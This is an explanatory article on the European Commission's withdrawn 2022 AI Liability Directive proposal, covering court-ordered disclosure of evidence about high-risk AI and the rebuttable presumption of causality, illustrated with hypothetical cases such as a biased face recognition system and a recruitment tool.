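# The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive: disclosure of evidence and the presumption of causality

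## The problem of proof and the limits of the proposal

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a proposed EU law to help people harmed by AI systems prove their case in national courts. The Commission presented it on 28 September 2022 as COM(2022) 496. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, never adopted it. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 with a notice in the EU's Official Journal, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

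The proposal concerned non-contractual liability, the duty to compensate for harm that does not arise from a contract, which English-speaking lawyers call tort. Each member state has its own liability law, and a directive binds the states to reach a certain result but lets them write the rules into their own codes. This directive would have added two narrow rules. National courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, meaning those for which the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, requires records, logs and risk management. Under certain conditions, courts would also have had to presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. Neither rule would have helped a person who had no claim under existing law.

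### What a claimant has to prove

In a fault-based claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally or negligently acted wrongfully or wrongfully failed to act. The claimant must also prove the damage and that the fault caused it. The claimant bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence on any of these points falls short. However, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the staff paper that accompanied the proposal, a few member states presume fault once the claimant has proved the damage and its cause.

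Negligence is often easy to prove when a person causes the harm. *AI liability in Europe* (Wendehorst, 2022) gives the example of a cleaner who knocks someone over. The injured person can normally show negligence without trouble, and the cleaner's employer may have to pay as well. If a cleaning robot causes the accident instead, the robot cannot be liable, and many courts refuse to extend the rules on an employer's liability for staff to machines. The injured person then has to show that the owner was at fault, for example by using the robot for the wrong task, failing to monitor it or skipping a software update.

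In recital 3 of the proposal (recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law), the Commission attributed the difficulty of proving causation to the AI system standing between the human act and the harm. The claimant must show that a particular input, for which the defendant is responsible, caused a particular output. If the system is opaque, nobody may be able to reconstruct how the input led to the output, and if it acts autonomously, no person chose the output. In recital 17 the Commission added that so many people design, develop and operate a high-risk system that the injured person may not know whom to sue.

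*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), by Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, all researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, works through an example accident in detail. A fleet of autonomous robots cleans a pedestrian zone while an employee supervises from a remote control room. One robot fails to detect a colourful baby stroller standing in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. It drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

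There are many possible causes. The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner, perhaps because a recent update had raised the confidence threshold for obstacles to reduce false alarms. The software's maker may have been slow to send out a fix for a known flaw, or the cleaning company slow to install it. The remote supervisor may have been inattentive or had a poor interface. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner that confuse image recognition, or someone may have jammed the sensors or broken into the control unit. Depending on the cause, the fault lies with the robot's manufacturer, the supplier of one component, the city or its contractor, or an unknown attacker.

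If the claimant's expert obtains all the logs and technical documents, she may be able to show that the stroller is missing from the robot's list of detected objects and that the raw sensor data look sound, which is evidence against jamming. She may infer that the failed detection is correlated with the decision to keep driving, but that does not rule out that an unbraked stroller rolled into the robot's path. The defendant may be able to show that the same robot would have behaved correctly in slightly different light. Also, often only the manufacturer holds the logs.

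The stroller case is invented, and the researchers chose it to be hard. They looked for accidents without insurance or a contract between the parties, and they assumed that the claimant sues the makers of the AI components. The Commission also lacked real cases to draw on. In its impact assessment, it conceded that these problems had not yet arisen in court because most such AI systems had not reached the market. It also had to estimate legal costs. For Austria, it estimated that AI involvement would add about EUR 6,500 to lawyers' fees at the low end and about EUR 58,000 at the high end. The stroller case does show that full access to the records may not be enough to prove causation, a problem that a right to disclosure alone would not have solved.

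### The package of 2022

The proposal was part of a package that included the AI Act and a new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act, a draft in 2022 and now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to prevent harm through safety requirements, record-keeping and administrative penalties. It provides no compensation, and the draft gave injured people no right to see the records that companies would have to keep. The Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The version in force in 2022 dated from 1985, and the Commission proposed its replacement, adopted in 2024, together with the AI liability proposal. Under the 1985 text, a private person could claim for death, personal injury or damage of more than EUR 500 to consumer property. Businesses could not claim, and the text did not cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

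The AI liability proposal covered fault by anyone, whether producer, service company or private user. It extended to any kind of damage that national law compensates and to any victim, including businesses and public bodies. In the stroller case, the family could have claimed against the robot's manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if they could prove a defect. A claim against the cleaning company for poor supervision would have needed proof of fault. So would a claim for the psychological trauma of the father who saw the collision, which the European Commission added in its version of the case. Wendehorst gave another example, in which a bank customer has to sell a business below its value because a flawed credit-scoring system wrongly marks the customer as a bad risk. Product liability does not cover this loss because it is purely financial.

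### The economic grounds

The Commission justified the proposal on economic grounds as well as by the need to compensate victims. It based the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market, so it had to argue that unclear and differing liability rules hold back trade. It cited a representative 2020 survey of European companies in which 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle. No other external obstacle ranked higher. The Commission also estimated that its preferred option would add between EUR 500 million and EUR 1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

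The 43% figure reflects what managers in a survey regarded as an obstacle, not what they would have done under a different law. Businesses also gave a different impression in the Commission's public consultation of 2021–22, where 52% of those answering (44 of 85) disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, and only 32% agreed.

The market figure is a forecast based on other estimates. A study by the consultancy Deloitte for the Commission multiplied the size of the AI market, sector by sector, by the share that unclear or divergent liability rules might affect. That share ran from about 20% in fields such as real estate to about 40% in health and transport. The result was an affected market of EUR 1.7 to 5.0 billion in 2021. Both ends of this range are 32% of the total market, so the spread comes entirely from two market-research firms' differing estimates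 of the EU's AI market, EUR 5.4 billion and EUR 15.5 billion. The forecast gain of EUR 500 million or more also assumes that the directive would have made the law clearer and more uniform, which critics doubted.

### Which claims fell within the proposal

Article 1 confined the proposal to fault-based, non-contractual civil claims. The damage had to occur after the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, which the Commission provisionally set at two years after the directive entered into force. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems, while the presumption of causality could have applied to any AI system.

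The proposal did not cover criminal liability. It also would not have affected the EU's rules on transport liability, claims under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, or the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms and exempts them from liability for some of what their users upload. Public authorities had no general exemption, since the Commission expected that the directive could apply to claims against the state.

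Because the proposal covered only fault-based claims, it would have mattered little when a self-driving car runs someone over, one of the most familiar AI accidents. As Wendehorst pointed out, the owner of a car in the vast majority of EU jurisdictions is strictly liable (liable without fault) for the injuries it causes and must carry insurance. The victim of a self-driving car is therefore no worse off than the victim of a human driver.

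Article 2 took its main definitions from the AI Act. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A user, called a "deployer" in the final AI Act, is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority. The damage had to come from the system's output, such as a score, a decision or a movement, or from its failure to produce an output when it should have. A duty of care meant a standard of conduct, set by EU or national law, for avoiding damage to protected interests such as life, property and fundamental rights. The injured person could have sued, as could their heirs, an insurer that had taken over the claim, or a body acting for a group of victims.

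### Harm from AI advice

Recital 15 narrowed the scope much further by excluding damage that results from a human assessment followed by a human act or omission, where the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a person, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. It gave the example of software that suggests a diagnosis to a physician, who then decides on the treatment. A court can judge the physician's conduct against a professional standard without knowing why the software suggested the wrong diagnosis.

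This works if the physician was careless. But a physician who reasonably trusted a well-tested tool may not have been careless, and the patient must then claim against the tool's provider and prove what went wrong inside the tool. Recital 3 describes this difficulty, but recital 15 removes the remedy in such cases.

Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) raises a related objection. A system that only advises can still do serious harm, because the people who make the final decision may rely heavily on its preliminary assessment and fail to examine it properly. But Frattone thought that courts could have fixed this problem with the help of the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023).

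Schufa is a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had failed to get a loan after Schufa passed on negative information about her asked the company for the data it held. Schufa told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not explain how it had weighed the factors, and said that its clients make the actual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The Court held that the score is itself such a decision when it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Frattone argued that, by the same logic, harm is not "caused by a human assessment" when an AI system's recommendation has substantially shaped that assessment.

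The text left some room for this argument. A recital guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does, and Article 2(5) required only that an output had caused the damage. Still, the Court was interpreting a different law. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, its ruling also depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A case against a hospital whose doctors regularly overrule the software would be quite different. The claimant would have had to prove how closely the staff followed the software, and the hospital would have held most of the evidence.

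### A floor under 27 legal systems

The proposal set minimum rules for the EU, an approach lawyers call minimum harmonisation. Article 1(4) would have let member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants. Under Article 1(3) and recitals 10 and 13, national law would have continued to define fault, causality and the types of damage that give rise to compensation. It would also have governed time limits, the division of liability among several wrongdoers, and the standard of proof, which is how certain a court must be before it accepts a fact.

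According to recital 14, a state could have kept its strict liability regimes, or rules that fully reversed the burden of proof by requiring the defendant to disprove fault. The Commission declined to impose such a reversal itself because it feared that higher liability risks would hamper innovation.

The Commission defended this restraint on practical grounds. Tort law has long national traditions, and the impact assessment dismissed broad harmonisation as unpromising. Rules about proof, by contrast, could fit into existing systems "without friction", because they left concepts such as fault and damage alone. The Commission's *AI Subsidiarity Grid* (2022), a paper on why the EU rather than the member states should act, warned that businesses and victims would otherwise face 27 different liability regimes. It noted that Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal had already mentioned initiatives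 on liability in their AI strategies.

But the directive would have set only a minimum, so states could still have adopted rules more favourable to claimants. Suppose the cleaning company runs the same robots in two countries, only one of which reverses the burden of proof. By default, the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, so the company would have faced a different level of risk in each country with or without the directive. The directive would have helped claimants in the less generous country, but the company would still have needed legal advice in both. Shortly before the Commission published its text, Wendehorst observed that maximum harmonisation, which forbids stricter national rules, could protect businesses from such differences.

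The proposal also did not settle what counts as fault in an AI accident, and Frattone criticised its vague thresholds, such as the "plausibility" of a claim or proof that is "excessively difficult". Courts in different countries could have interpreted these terms differently. Frattone concluded that the directive would have helped victims more than businesses. If so, the economic forecast is the weaker part of the Commission's case, because the Commission expected the gain to come largely from legal certainty for companies.

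Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, later also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is a weak reason for having no EU law at all, because 27 national regimes without common minimum rules are fragmented too. It is a better reason for a more ambitious law. Hacker (2024), in a study for the European Parliament, recommended a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state. Bertolini, in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), also written for the Parliament, wanted uniform strict liability for high-risk systems. He considered the Commission's original text worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability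 for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

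## How courts could order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI

Article 3 of the proposal set out how an injured person could have obtained the records of a high-risk system. In a hypothetical case, a 57-year-old accountant applies for a job online. A recruitment system, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, rejects her four minutes later, before anyone at the company has read her application. She suspects that the system marks down older applicants. The employer is the system's user, and a software company is its provider. She wants the employer's log of how the system handled her application and the provider's records of the data it used to train and test the system.

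### Before a lawsuit

The accountant has not sued anyone yet, so Article 3 would have treated her as a "potential claimant". She would first have had to ask the employer or the provider for the evidence. If they refused, she could have gone to court with facts and evidence that made a claim for damages plausible. The speed of the rejection and a CV that meets every requirement in the advertisement would have helped. Article 3 set no deadline for answering her request and did not settle whether silence counted as a refusal. If she had already sued, she could have asked the court directly.

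A court could have ordered disclosure from the provider, the user, or anyone who takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act, for example by selling the system under their own name. A firm that only supplied training data might have no such duties and still hold the records a claimant most needs, although the Commission assumed in its explanatory memorandum that parties without duties under the Act have no access to the evidence.

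In some countries, a request for evidence before a lawsuit would have been new. Belgium wrote in the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) that Article 3 would be a problem because Belgian law recognises neither preliminary evidence nor potential claimants. Czechia allows disclosure before trial only in claims for breaches of competition law. Danish courts, however, can take evidence before a lawsuit in certain circumstances.

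Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, expected court fees for a disclosure request to be much lower than those for a full claim. He also thought courts and companies would benefit, because people who find too little evidence may decide not to sue. Article 3 had no rule on costs, and Czechia asked the Council who would pay for the procedure and whether a person might complete it without learning whom to sue.

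The accountant also has to know that an AI system rejected her. Ziosi, Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *The EU AI Liability Directive (AILD)*, called this the "information gap". They criticised the proposal for putting disclosure ahead of people's knowledge that an AI system had harmed or discriminated against them. Article 3 would not have closed the gap, because a disclosure request had to concern a specific system.

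### What the court could have ordered

Article 3(4) would have required the court to limit disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. In recital 20, the Commission gave the example of releasing only the parts of a data set that a claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. The accountant might have obtained the log entries for her own application and the results of any tests for age bias, but probably not the source code or the files of every other applicant.

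The provider would probably have objected that the records contain trade secrets. The court could still have ordered disclosure, but it would first have had to weigh the provider's interest in secrecy, and the interests of any third parties, against the accountant's need for the evidence. If it ordered disclosure, it could have restricted who could read the documents, attend the hearings or see the transcripts, even after the case had ended.

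Czech courts already work in a similar way. According to Czechia's reply to the Council, a trade secret is no reason to withhold evidence, and special rules keep it confidential. In a 2014 judgment that Frattone cited in the Verfassungsblog article, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave secrecy more weight and protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. A balancing test could produce either result. Hacker suggested guidelines based on US experience with protective orders, which can let a party withhold a trade secret or reveal it only in a specified way.

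Anyone who received an order would have had "appropriate procedural remedies" against it, such as an appeal. The member states would have chosen the form of these remedies.

Article 3(3) would also have let courts order the preservation of evidence, such as logs that a company might otherwise delete or overwrite. But only a "claimant" could have asked for this, which Article 2(6) defined as someone bringing a claim. The accountant could therefore have asked for disclosure before suing, but not for preservation, even though her first request would have warned the employer that the logs might be used against it. National law might have allowed preservation before a lawsuit. Czech courts, for example, can secure evidence at that stage if it would probably be impossible or very difficult to obtain later.

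### When a defendant disobeys

Suppose the accountant sues the provider, and the court orders the provider to disclose its records on training data. If the provider disobeyed, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume that it had breached its duty of care in the way the evidence was meant to prove, in this case by failing to use training data of sufficient quality, as the AI Act requires. The provider could have rebutted the presumption with contrary evidence. The same rule would have applied to a defendant who disobeyed an order to preserve evidence.

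At this step, the court would have presumed only the breach of duty, not that poor data led to the rejection or that the rejection caused a loss. Bertolini called this limit arbitrary, because causation can be at least as hard to prove as fault. The Commission dealt with causation separately in Article 4. A breach presumed under Article 3(5) could have counted as fault under that article, but further conditions would have applied.

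The presumption would have applied only to a defendant in a claim for damages. If a company disobeyed an order before any lawsuit, or as a third party to one, the court would have had to use its ordinary means of enforcement. Refusing the accountant's first private request would not have triggered the presumption either, as the Commission made clear in recital 17.

EU discrimination law gives such a refusal more weight. The leading case is *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2012. Meister, a Russian engineer living in Germany, applied twice for a post as a software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She sued for compensation and for the file of the person it had hired. The Court held that she had no right to the file, but that a national court may count an employer's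 refusal to give any information among the facts that suggest discrimination.

Hacker considered the difference justified, because under Article 3 a claimant could eventually have obtained the evidence through a court order. Recital 17 also seems to leave the *Meister* rule intact. It excludes only the automatic presumption, so the accountant could still have argued under discrimination law that the employer's refusal was suspicious.

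Varošanec and Vellinga (2023), in *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, saw a loophole in Article 3(5). A company with a valuable secret could disobey a disclosure order, accept the presumption and pay compensation, and nobody would learn what was wrong with its system. The victim would have been worse off if the presumption in Article 4 did not apply, because she would have had to prove causation without the records and might have received nothing.

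### Two disputed readings

Under Article 3(2), once a lawsuit had begun, the court could order a person listed in Article 3(1) to disclose evidence only if the claimant had made "all proportionate attempts" to get it from the defendant. The list includes providers and users who are defendants. On a literal reading, the accountant would have had to try every reasonable way of getting the records from the provider before the court could order the provider to disclose them. Hacker and Bertolini both read the condition this way, and Bertolini warned that it would encourage defendants to obstruct.

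The Commission meant Article 3(2) more narrowly, describing it in its memorandum as a condition for getting evidence from providers or users who are not defendants. Under recital 20, too, courts should turn to third parties only if the claimant cannot obtain the evidence from the defendant. The Council presidency read the condition the same way when it questioned member states in 2024, and Czechia told the Council that it seemed reasonable.

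The narrower reading also fits the rest of the article better. The wider one would require "all proportionate attempts" from a person who had already sued, but only one refused request from a person who had not. If the accountant sued only the employer, she would have had to seek the training records from the employer before the court could order the provider to disclose them. Still, the drafting was careless, and adding the words "other than the defendant" would have prevented the dispute.

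The proposal's text limited the disclosure rule to fault-based claims. Under Article 1(1)(a), disclosure was meant to help claimants substantiate a "fault-based" claim, and Article 2(5) made fault part of the definition of a "claim for damages", the term used throughout Article 3. Varošanec and Vellinga also read the proposal this way, but Hacker held that the rule would have served strict-liability claims too. Member states could have extended disclosure to strict liability, but would not have had to.

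Czechia asked the Council to clarify whether liability for discrimination is fault-based or strict, since the proposal would not cover strict liability. The answer could have mattered to the accountant.

### The plausibility test

People who lacked evidence would still have needed some to use Article 3. Hacker compared this with EU discrimination law, where claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and noted that even this first step often overwhelms them. Frattone, on Verfassungsblog, saw the same risk in Article 3. For example, a court might have expected the accountant to produce statistics on how the system treats older applicants, which only the employer or the provider is likely to have.

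But if claimants didn't have to meet any test, a competitor could start a case merely to find out how a rival's system works. Hacker accepted that companies need protection from this and from vexatious lawsuits. He proposed that ordinary claimants should have to show only damage and the involvement of an AI system, while competitors would still have to show a plausible claim.

The accountant could easily have met Hacker's test, but so could every other applicant the system rejected. Courts would then have had to turn away weak requests as unnecessary or disproportionate. It is hard to know how much stricter the Commission's test would have been, because the proposal did not define plausibility and no court ever applied it.

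### Unreadable and missing records

The disclosed records would mostly have been technical documentation and logs, according to *Opinion 42/2023 on the Proposals for two Directives on AI liability rules* (2023). The opinion came from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS warned that only a handful of experts might understand such records, and recommended that companies also provide clear explanations.

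Hacker agreed. The records required by the AI Act are written for developers and regulators, but under the directive claimants, lawyers and judges would have had to use them. They could have called expert witnesses, but these are expensive. But Hacker also saw an advantage in Article 3, because companies would mostly have handed over documents they already had, at little extra cost. Writing explanations for laypeople would have reduced that advantage.

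Records may also be missing. Article 3 covered only evidence at the company's disposal, and outsiders can hardly tell what that includes. If the provider had never produced the figures on discriminatory effects that the AI Act requires in its documentation, it would have had no figures to disclose. It would therefore not have disobeyed the order, and the court could not have presumed a breach under Article 3(5). In the accountant's lawsuit, that provider might have been better off than one that had the figures and withheld them.

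In recital 16, the Commission expected disclosure to encourage companies to keep proper records. In this case, the provider would instead have had an incentive not to keep them, although a regulator could still have penalised it under the AI Act. To address this, Hacker proposed that the duty to disclose also cover evidence that the company is legally required to have, even if the company must create the documents for the case.

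### Systems outside the high-risk class

Hacker considered the restriction to high-risk systems the biggest problem. The EDPS gave the example of AI that decides who may buy home or liability insurance. Such a system may fall outside the high-risk class and still cause serious harm, and its victims may have just as much trouble obtaining evidence. The EDPS therefore wanted Article 3 to cover all AI systems. In his later study for the Parliament, Hacker proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems.

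Member states disagreed about limiting the rules to high-risk systems. Belgium told the Council that the AI Act's risk classes were a poor basis for liability rules, and asked why victims of AI systems that the Act prohibits should get no help. Denmark wanted the whole directive to cover only high-risk systems.

In recital 18, the Commission defended limiting disclosure to high-risk systems as proportionate, because operators of lower-risk systems should not have to document them as thoroughly. But Article 3 covered only evidence that a company already had, so a wider rule would not have forced anyone to create new records. A better argument for the limit is that a wider rule would have exposed more companies to requests and to disputes over trade secrets. Even that argument is somewhat weaker because, as Hacker pointed out, the parallel disclosure rule proposed for product liability had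 no such limit.

### Delay and cost

Bertolini expected disclosure to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. A court needs time to decide what is necessary and proportionate, and the defendant can stall by arguing over it. A defendant can also hand over so much material that the claimant cannot find the relevant part. Bertolini made these points about the product liability rule but also applied them to Article 3, where he thought having to approach the company first would make these problems worse.

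The Commission expected the opposite. It thought early disclosure would prevent hopeless lawsuits, and the presumption in Article 3(5) would spare claimants a long struggle to enforce an order. This is plausible if the company cooperates or the records quickly show that there is no case. If the company contests every step, Bertolini's prediction is more likely.

Article 3 did not specify which court would hear disclosure requests, and this could have added to claimants' costs. Hacker wanted claimants to be able to request disclosure from the court that would hear the main claim, usually where the damage occurred, so that they would not need lawyers in the provider's home country. The accountant, who has lost only a chance at a job, might well have given up at this point, while an insurer that had taken over a large injury claim could have afforded to continue.

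## How the presumption of a causal link would have worked

A claimant who had the defendant's records and proved a breach of duty could still lose, because she also had to show that the breach made a difference. Article 4 of the proposal dealt with this problem, which Hacker illustrated with an invented case. A woman robs a bank, and a security camera films her face. The bank runs the footage through face recognition software, which identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as very likely the robber. The match automatically freezes all her assets. She misses payments, loses her home and owes penalties on her credit line. A few weeks later, the software turns out to have been wrong. Only 25% of the images in its training data showed women, and both the developer, SmartView Ltd, and the bank knew this.

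### What the court would have presumed

The causal chain runs from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output, and from the output to the damage. In Ms Smith's claim against SmartView, the fault is the choice of training data, the output is the false match, and the damage is the penalties and the loss of her home. Article 4 would have created a presumption only for the link between fault and output. Ms Smith would still have had to prove the fault, the damage and the link between output and damage.

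Ms Smith would find the link between fault and output the hardest to prove. As Hacker pointed out, even a system trained on equal numbers of men and women makes mistakes, so it might have falsely matched her too. Suppose SmartView's software falsely matches three innocent women, and balanced training data would have spared two of them. Each of the three can say that the skewed data probably caused her false match, but none can show that she is one of the two. A court that demands near certainty would dismiss all three claims. Under the presumption, SmartView would have had to show that the skewed data made no difference in Ms Smith's case.

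### The three conditions

Article 4(1) would have required the court to apply the presumption if:

1. the claimant had proved that the defendant, or someone for whom the defendant was responsible, had breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred", or the court had presumed such a breach because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order;
2. the circumstances made it reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output; and
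3. the claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The European Commission explained in recital 22 how the purpose of a duty would have mattered. A person claiming for injury could have relied on a breach of instructions for use meant to prevent injury, but not on a provider's failure to file documents with an authority.

Recital 25 explains the likelihood condition by contrasting cases like these. If a company must keep its cleaning robot within a certain area but lets it leave, and the robot hits someone outside that area, it is reasonably likely that the company's fault influenced what the robot did. If the company only forgot to register the robot, the condition is not met, because a registered robot would have moved in the same way.

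The likelihood condition concerned the same link that the court would then have presumed, so the claimant would have needed some indication that the fault influenced the output, though much less than full proof. Article 4 did not specify who had to establish this likelihood. Hacker thought member states could have required courts to investigate it themselves, perhaps with help from machine learning experts.

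Belgium objected to the test concerning the purpose of the duty. It told the Council that under Belgian law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault, whatever interest the rule protects. It therefore thought the proposal defined fault, which the Commission had promised to leave to national law. But a Belgian claimant who failed this test would have lost only the presumption, and could still have proved causation in the usual way. France feared that courts would get caught up in arguments about the theoretical purpose of each rule. This objection is harder to answer, because many rules serve several purposes.

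### Duties that are not about AI

Bertolini argued that only the breach of an AI-specific duty could have triggered the presumption. On this reading, it would not have applied to a defendant who broke traffic rules or professional standards while using an AI system.

The proposal's text contradicts Bertolini. Article 4(1)(a) referred to any duty of care "laid down in Union or national law". Recital 23 includes duties that apply whether or not anyone uses AI, and recital 24 gives traffic rules as an example. The Commission's memorandum also mentions EU rules on drones. His claim holds only for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4(2) limited the presumption against them to breaches of certain AI Act requirements.

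The presumption would still have applied to a breach of a general duty only if the breach was likely to have influenced the AI system's output. Setting a car's autonomous mode to exceed the speed limit could have met this condition, but driving with an expired licence probably could not have.

### Different rules for different defendants

The remaining paragraphs of Article 4 adapted the presumption to the type of system and defendant. The examples in the table are based on Hacker's.

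| Claim | Additional rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4(2) | The claimant must prove a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training and testing data, transparency, design for human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction or recall | SmartView trains face recognition software on too few images of women |
| Against the user of a high-risk system, Article 4(3) | It is enough to prove that the user ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system as required, or fed it irrelevant data; other breaches of duty can also count | The bank ignores an instruction to have staff check each match |
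| Over any other AI system, Article 4(5) | The court must find it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link between fault and output | A company fails to monitor a text generator, which posts an insult about someone on a social network |
| Against a private user, Article 4(6) | The user must have materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or failed to set them although required and able to do so | A homeowner puts a robot mower on a gravel path, and it throws a stone at a pedestrian |

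Only listed breaches could have triggered the presumption against providers of high-risk systems, whereas the list for users was open. Belgium asked the Council about this difference. According to recital 26, the lists differed because the AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems but leaves room for other duties on users. Czechia questioned the closed list because Article 4 had no such limit for lower-risk systems. A breach of a general duty of care could therefore have triggered the presumption against the provider of an ordinary chatbot, but not against the provider of a high-risk system.

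When deciding whether a provider had breached one of the listed requirements, the court would also have had to consider the provider's risk management, including which safety measures it had adopted or rejected.

For lower-risk systems, much would have depended on the meaning of "excessively difficult". In recital 28, the Commission named autonomy and opacity as sources of difficulty, and added that the claimant need not explain how these characteristics made the causal link harder to prove. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a brief for the German think tank cep, considered the conditions for the presumption appropriate overall but wanted the directive to define "excessively difficult". Belgium asked why victims of lower-risk systems should have less protection.

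On a literal reading, this stricter rule would also have applied to AI systems that the AI Act prohibits, because the Act does not class them as high-risk. Hacker instead proposed strict liability for prohibited systems or, failing that, a presumption of fault and causation that the defendant could not rebut.

The presumption could have applied to private users only if their own conduct added to the risk. Someone who simply switched on a system for its intended purpose would not have faced it. Hacker thought it fair to include people who clearly misuse a system, because their victims find it just as hard to prove causation as the victims of companies do.

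### Evidence that could defeat the presumption

For high-risk systems, Article 4(4) would have barred the court from applying the presumption if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link between fault and output. In recital 27, the Commission cited the documents and logs that the AI Act requires as an example of such evidence. It hoped the exception would encourage companies to keep these records and disclose them.

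But a claimant might have lost the presumption because she had obtained the records. It was also unclear whether she had "reasonable access" to expertise if she could pay for an expert. Hacker thought the exception probably did not cover paid expertise, since recital 27 mentions only documents and logs, and the Commission wanted to spare claimants unnecessary expense.

France described to the Council a claimant whose expert report is inconclusive. She could lose the presumption because she had access to expertise, and then lose the case because the report proved nothing. The word "sufficient" in Article 4(4) would probably have protected her, because an inconclusive report is not sufficient evidence. But the parties could still have argued at length about what she was able to prove before the court decided who had the burden of proof.

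The defendant could have rebutted the presumption under Article 4(7), in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

### The updated text of July 2024

The final AI Act changed the numbering and some of the duties that Article 4 referred to. In July 2024, the European Commission therefore sent the Council an updated proposal, which left the three conditions, the exception and the right to rebut unchanged. For providers, it mainly corrected the references to the AI Act.

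The changes for users, now called deployers, were more substantial. The 2022 text had mentioned monitoring together with the duty to follow the instructions. The new version added a separate point for deployers who failed to monitor the system or, where appropriate, suspend its use. It also required input data to be "sufficiently representative", not just relevant, so a hospital that supplied relevant data from only one group of patients, for example, might now have been at fault.

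France thought the update had missed some of the AI Act's new duties. It suggested adding the duty to ensure that staff understand AI and the duty of some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The list also did not cover providers of general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk, and France asked about them.

### Ms Smith's claim against the developer

SmartView is a provider, and Hacker treated its software as high-risk. Ms Smith would have had to prove that the training data did not adequately represent the people on whom the bank would use the software. Article 3 could have given her access to the records, but she would have needed an expert to analyse them.

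The purpose of the duty could have been a bigger obstacle for Ms Smith than Hacker's account suggests. The AI Act's requirements aim to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. SmartView could have argued that they do not directly protect anyone from eviction or late-payment penalties. Ms Smith could have replied that the rules on training data are meant to stop a system from working worse for women, and that her losses resulted from this failure. It is hard to predict which argument a court would have accepted.

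The other conditions would have been easier to meet. Software trained on few women is reasonably likely to be worse at telling women apart. Because the freeze followed automatically from the match, Ms Smith could have used bank statements and letters from her landlord to prove that the match caused her losses.

The court would then have presumed that the skewed data caused the false match, and SmartView would have had to pay for experts to rebut this. It could, for instance, have retrained the software on equal numbers of men and women and rerun the footage. If the new version also matched Ms Smith, perhaps because she closely resembles the robber, SmartView would have had a good argument that its fault made no difference. It could also have invoked the exception in Article 4(4), arguing that Ms Smith had the data and an expert who could run the same test.

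Hacker thought the presumption would have reduced claimants' costs, but only to a limited extent. Ms Smith would no longer have had to pay an expert to trace the effect of the bad data on the match, but she would still have needed one to prove that the data breached the AI Act. Belgium told the Council that the system was too complicated for the little that victims would gain.

### Ms Smith's claim against the bank

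The bank, as the user, froze the assets without having anyone check the match. If SmartView's instructions required such a check, the bank breached its duties under the AI Act, and Ms Smith could have relied on Article 4(3).

However, a check takes place after the software has produced the match, so the bank could have replied that the match would have been the same without one. Hacker considered this an easy way to rebut the presumption. The presumption might not even have applied, since a missing check is unlikely to have influenced the match. Ms Smith needed a presumption that the missing check caused the damage, and Article 4 did not provide one.

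Belgium made the same objection to the monitoring duty in the updated text. Hacker also found the flaw in the rules for providers. A system that does not allow proper human oversight may produce the same output as one that does, and some of the explanations the transparency rules require come only after the output.

The Commission might have answered, as in recital 15, that courts can judge human conduct without such help. Hacker disagreed, since there are no settled standards for proper oversight. The Commission's answer is fairly convincing in this case, because a judge could compare Ms Smith's photograph with the footage and consider whether a careful employee would have stopped the freeze. Judging the employee's conduct would be much harder if the software had scored thousands of transactions and the employee had seen only the score.

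Ms Smith might have done better to accuse the bank of a different fault. According to recital 24, national duties of care can require users to choose a system with particular characteristics for a task, or not to expose certain groups of people to a system. The bank knew that few of the training images showed women but used the software to identify a woman. If national law treated this as a breach of duty, the fault came before the match, and the presumption could have helped her. The bank would then have had to show that suitable software would also have picked her.

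A failure to suspend the software could have worked in a similar way. If the software had already misidentified several women, the bank arguably should have stopped using it, and there would then have been no match with Ms Smith.

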